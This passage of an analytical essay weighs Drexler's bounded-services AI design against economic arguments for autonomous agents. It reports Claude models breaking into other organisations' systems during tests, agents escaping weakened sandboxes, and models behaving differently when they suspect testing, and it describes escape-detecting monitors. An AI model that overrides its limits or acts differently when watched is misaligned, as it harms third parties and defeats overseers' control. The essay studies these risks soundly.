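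Outside fictional scenarios, the best-documented cases look more like excessive persistence than pursuit of the systems' own goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further cases in which Claude overstepped its limits on real websites, with minimal real-world impact.

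Models that overstep in this way need not have any goal beyond the assigned task. Training on difficult problems rewards a model for getting past obstacles, and a model may learn to do so even when the obstacle is a restriction it should respect. This is contingent agency, and it supports Drexler's view that a foundational drive isn't needed to explain such behaviour. But it is a problem for his architecture, which relies on limits to a task's scope, budget and authority. A model that treats those limits as obstacles can break them just to complete the task it was given.

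People therefore can't rely on the model to observe its own limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is close to Drexler's idea of independent monitoring, and it doesn't depend on knowing why the model tried to escape.

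Newer models also seem to behave better. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is less prone to breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, Anthropic's O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

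These improvements are hard to interpret because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined models' internal workings as well as their answers. The audit linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

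A model might follow the rules because it thinks someone is watching, and break them in ordinary use. It might also break them because it believes the situation is an exercise with no real consequences, which is what Claude's instructions had described in the four security incidents. A low rate of misconduct in tests is therefore weaker evidence about a model's goals when the model can tell it is being tested.

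## Does economic pressure favour autonomous agents?

Even if training doesn't give AI systems goals of their own, people might build autonomous agents because they are more profitable. The best-known argument for this is Gwern's essay against Karnofsky's proposal for Tool AI, which would advise people and leave action to them. Gwern expects systems that act to displace systems that only advise, because acting systems save the cost of human action and because choosing actions also makes a system more intelligent.

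### The cost of waiting for people

Customers mostly want results, and advice is only a step towards them. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, and might be happier not to drive at all. Human involvement also slows decisions. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed.

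Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 10 hours of human work and 90 hours of machine work. If the machines become ten times faster, their part falls to 9 hours and the project takes 19, making it about five times faster. If they become a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours, making it about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would leave the 10 human hours, so the project can never become more than ten times faster. As the machines improve, the company gains more and more by cutting the human hours.

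Gwern adds that people eventually stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click. If people can no longer judge a machine's choices, keeping them involved may slow the machine down without adding safety.

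Choosing actions can also help a system learn and reason. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. An AI system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which examples to study or which part of an image to examine. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool once it has learned when acting doesn't help, because it can always limit itself to giving advice.

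These are good arguments against AI that only advises. But Gwern uses "agents" to mean systems that take actions, and none of these examples requires a goal that outlasts the task. A drug trial that can stop early, for instance, needs no goal beyond testing the drug. Drexler's systems may do all of these things within bounded tasks.

### Fewer decisions

Drexler's synthesis also limits the delay from human decisions, because people make only the main ones, choosing among plans that AI systems then carry out. Many of the projects he has in mind are slow for other reasons. If trials of the tuberculosis drug took 150 weeks and the officials spent 3 weeks on their decisions, removing the officials would save only about 2% of the time.

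When the machines work fast, the time people spend on decisions again limits the project's speed. Suppose the 10 human hours in the 100-hour project consist of 40 decisions of 15 minutes each. Each decision covers work that originally took the machines a little over two hours. Cutting the 40 decisions to four reduces the human time to one hour, so the project could go up to a hundred times faster. But each decision then covers more than 22 hours of that original work. People still make the main decisions, but they know less about what they are approving, and more of the result depends on choices that nobody examined.

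In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argued that merging all the roles into one opaque process would be costly and would only seem simpler. One reader feared instead that keeping the roles separate would be too slow or expensive for many uses. Another replied that it might need 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware, but would be worth the money wherever users are accountable for bad results, because it lowers the risk of an AI system bankrupting the company.

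The second reader answered the objection about speed by suggesting that AI models could judge whether plans matched people's preferences. The critic, who had thought that people would be consulted on each decision, then dropped the objection. But this solution saves time by removing people from the step where Drexler most wants them.

### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He summed up his objections as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

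Ngo used his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split that understanding between services, or how a service that understood the ideas would work with one that wrote about them. He accepted that a capable AI might have separate parts, but thought that if people had to specify those parts, or even understand how they fitted together, the AI would lose out to systems that learned their own internal structure.

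Drexler has answered objections like this by pointing out that many skills have little direct connection to each other. For example, a system that designs organic molecules rarely needs ancient Greek. This is convincing for chemistry and Greek, but less so for writing an essay that draws on everything the writer knows about a subject.

Language models have since weakened Ngo's example in another way. A single general model can read Drexler's report and write the whole essay as one bounded task, and Drexler allows a model of any capability to fill any role. He therefore no longer needs to show that people can combine many weak services, but he has to rely on powerful models, so people must worry about what each one learned in training.

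Large projects also need something to assign the work. Ngo thought that a service able to combine others for any task would need superhuman planning and broad knowledge of the world. It might also need unlimited time to carry out complex plans, which would make it hard to keep bounded. He guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded ones too, and doubted that the result would be competitive.

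Software developers already use simple programs to oversee AI agents. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, describes programs that feed coding agents continuous work from a backlog of jobs, so that people step in only when something fails. Such a program needs no goals of its own. But a backlog that people and other programs keep refilling has no natural end, so the limits Drexler wants have to come from elsewhere, such as a monthly budget that someone must renew.

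### A company without a chief executive

Ngo also expected companies to remove people from systems of services for efficiency. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI system proposes, or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. As this continues, the services merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them. Its owners may then give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value".

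People would have chosen the goal of making money, so in one sense the system would have no goal of its own. But it would pursue that goal across every task without ever finishing, and there might be nobody left in the company with the knowledge or authority to change the goal. In practice the system would be an autonomous agent, even if each service inside it did only short jobs. Bostrom's reasoning would apply too, since more resources and continued operation would nearly always help it make more money.

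Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this outcome was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's own warnings about it are brief. In a note to his November 2025 post on why AI systems don't want anything, he listed "economic optimisation pressures on AI/corporate entities" among the sources of contingent agency and added "beware!" He revised the post in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. Its warning is about "profit maximization by AI/corporate entities", which is even closer to Ngo's example.

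In the revised post, Drexler also argues that he needs to show only that some designs and ways of developing AI remain steerable, while anyone who says that capable AI must become dangerous has to show this for every sufficiently capable system. This is a fair reply to people who think autonomous agents are inevitable, but it doesn't establish which designs companies will choose when they compete for profit.

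### Racing for power

Someone might want an autonomous agent even if it brought no extra profit. A government that thought an agent could give it decisive power over its rivals might build one quickly and worry about control later. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Drexler repeats his view that powerful agents would add little value. That won't deter a government that disagrees or thinks an agent would be quicker to build, and a single such government could endanger everyone else.

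In his 2019 report, Drexler suggested that powerful services would come before powerful agents, so people would have time to use the services to prepare strong defences. It isn't clear why there would be such an interval. As soon as good planning services existed, someone could connect one to a service that carries out plans, give both access to the internet and tell them to pursue a lasting goal.

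Drexler writes in the open agency essay that safety requires systems that together make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve. He doesn't think this takes a world-dominating AI agent, but concedes that it "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve". Ngo was more pessimistic. He expected unified agents to eventually overtake systems of services, and thought people shouldn't rely on global coordination to prevent this because humans are generally bad at it.

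Drexler has since argued that racing is a bad bet, notably in his May 2025 post *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. Part of his reasoning, given in his synthesis, is that no government can be justifiably confident of winning, because none can know how fast algorithms will improve, what its rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would end.

Drexler also argues that abundance makes winning less valuable. Suppose two rivals each control half the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total a thousandfold. If they share the gains equally, each ends up with 1,000 times what it has now. If one wins the race and takes 90%, it ends up with 1,800 times. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, so every doubling of resources is worth the same. Sharing is then worth the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, and winning is worth the logarithm of 1,800,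 about 7.5. Even if the loser were no worse off than today, racing would be the better choice only for a rival with at least a 92% chance of winning.

The calculation assumes that the other side will share. A government that expects to lose everything if it holds back faces a different choice, and Drexler accepts that abundance alone won't remove this fear. He wants rivals to be able to verify each other's actions and to build defences strong enough to make attack pointless. Both would require a lot of coordination, which he says is hard to achieve.

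### The price of keeping AI as a tool

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a 2025 RAND report by Tobias Sytsma, estimates how much economic growth a society would give up by restricting AI to a supporting role. It compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do their jobs without them, and companies can add AI workers by buying more computing power.

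In Agent World, output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and the combined labour of people and AI:

Y = K^α × [A × (L_H + ωL_AI)]^(1−α)

L_H is the number of human workers and L_AI the number of AI workers. ω is how much one AI worker produces compared with one person, and Sytsma tried values from 1 to 10. The exponent α, set at 0.35, reflects how strongly output depends on capital. Tool World has no AI workers, so labour in the equation can grow only as fast as the human workforce.

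Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, varying the most uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median gap was 2.6 points, because explosive growth in some runs pulled up the average. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2% of runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing power.

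These are large sums to forgo, but they measure the value of automated labour, not of AI with its own goals. Human labour limits Tool World by definition, and its economy grew only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than one without AI. Drexler's proposal lets AI do whole tasks, including research, so many of his systems would count as workers in Agent World. Sytsma describes the agents as replicating themselves, but in the equations companies run more of them as computing gets cheaper, which doesn't require any AI system to want copies of itself.

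The model also assumes that the agents are safe. Sytsma calculated that the benefits of Tool World that the model leaves out, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's current annual output to make up for the lost growth. The figure depends on how strongly society wants to avoid risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly modest threshold, given what a catastrophe could cost.

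One of the results fits Drexler's argument less well. In the model, economies in which AI made up at least 90% of researchers grew far faster by 2045, while those with smaller shares gained much less. If that is right, the last human bottlenecks may limit growth the most, and Drexler would keep some of them on purpose. The model doesn't include an economy in which AI does nearly all the work and people keep the main decisions, so it gives no estimate of how much growth his proposal would give up.

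### What customers are buying

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This is plainly true in the software industry's sense of "agentic". Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

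Suppose a company asks a coding agent to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language, and the agent finishes in 10 days with one engineer supervising. The job is large but bounded, and an agent that also pursued its own projects would be worth less to the company. However, the agent produces 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully. Even customers who don't want AI with its own goals may therefore buy work faster than they can check it.

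Most coding agents still work alone only briefly. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. But people were giving it more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

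Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It contrasted the 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because an AI system can finish in minutes what takes a person hours.

Agents still fail often enough to give companies a commercial reason to keep people involved. When staff delegate research tasks that take people two to four hours, agents complete 46% of them, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), and that OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development". The commercial reason to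 keep people involved will weaken as agents improve.

Companies can also decide to put control first, for example by training their models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a restriction. But that policy would be harder to keep if competitors' models finished more tasks by ignoring such limits.
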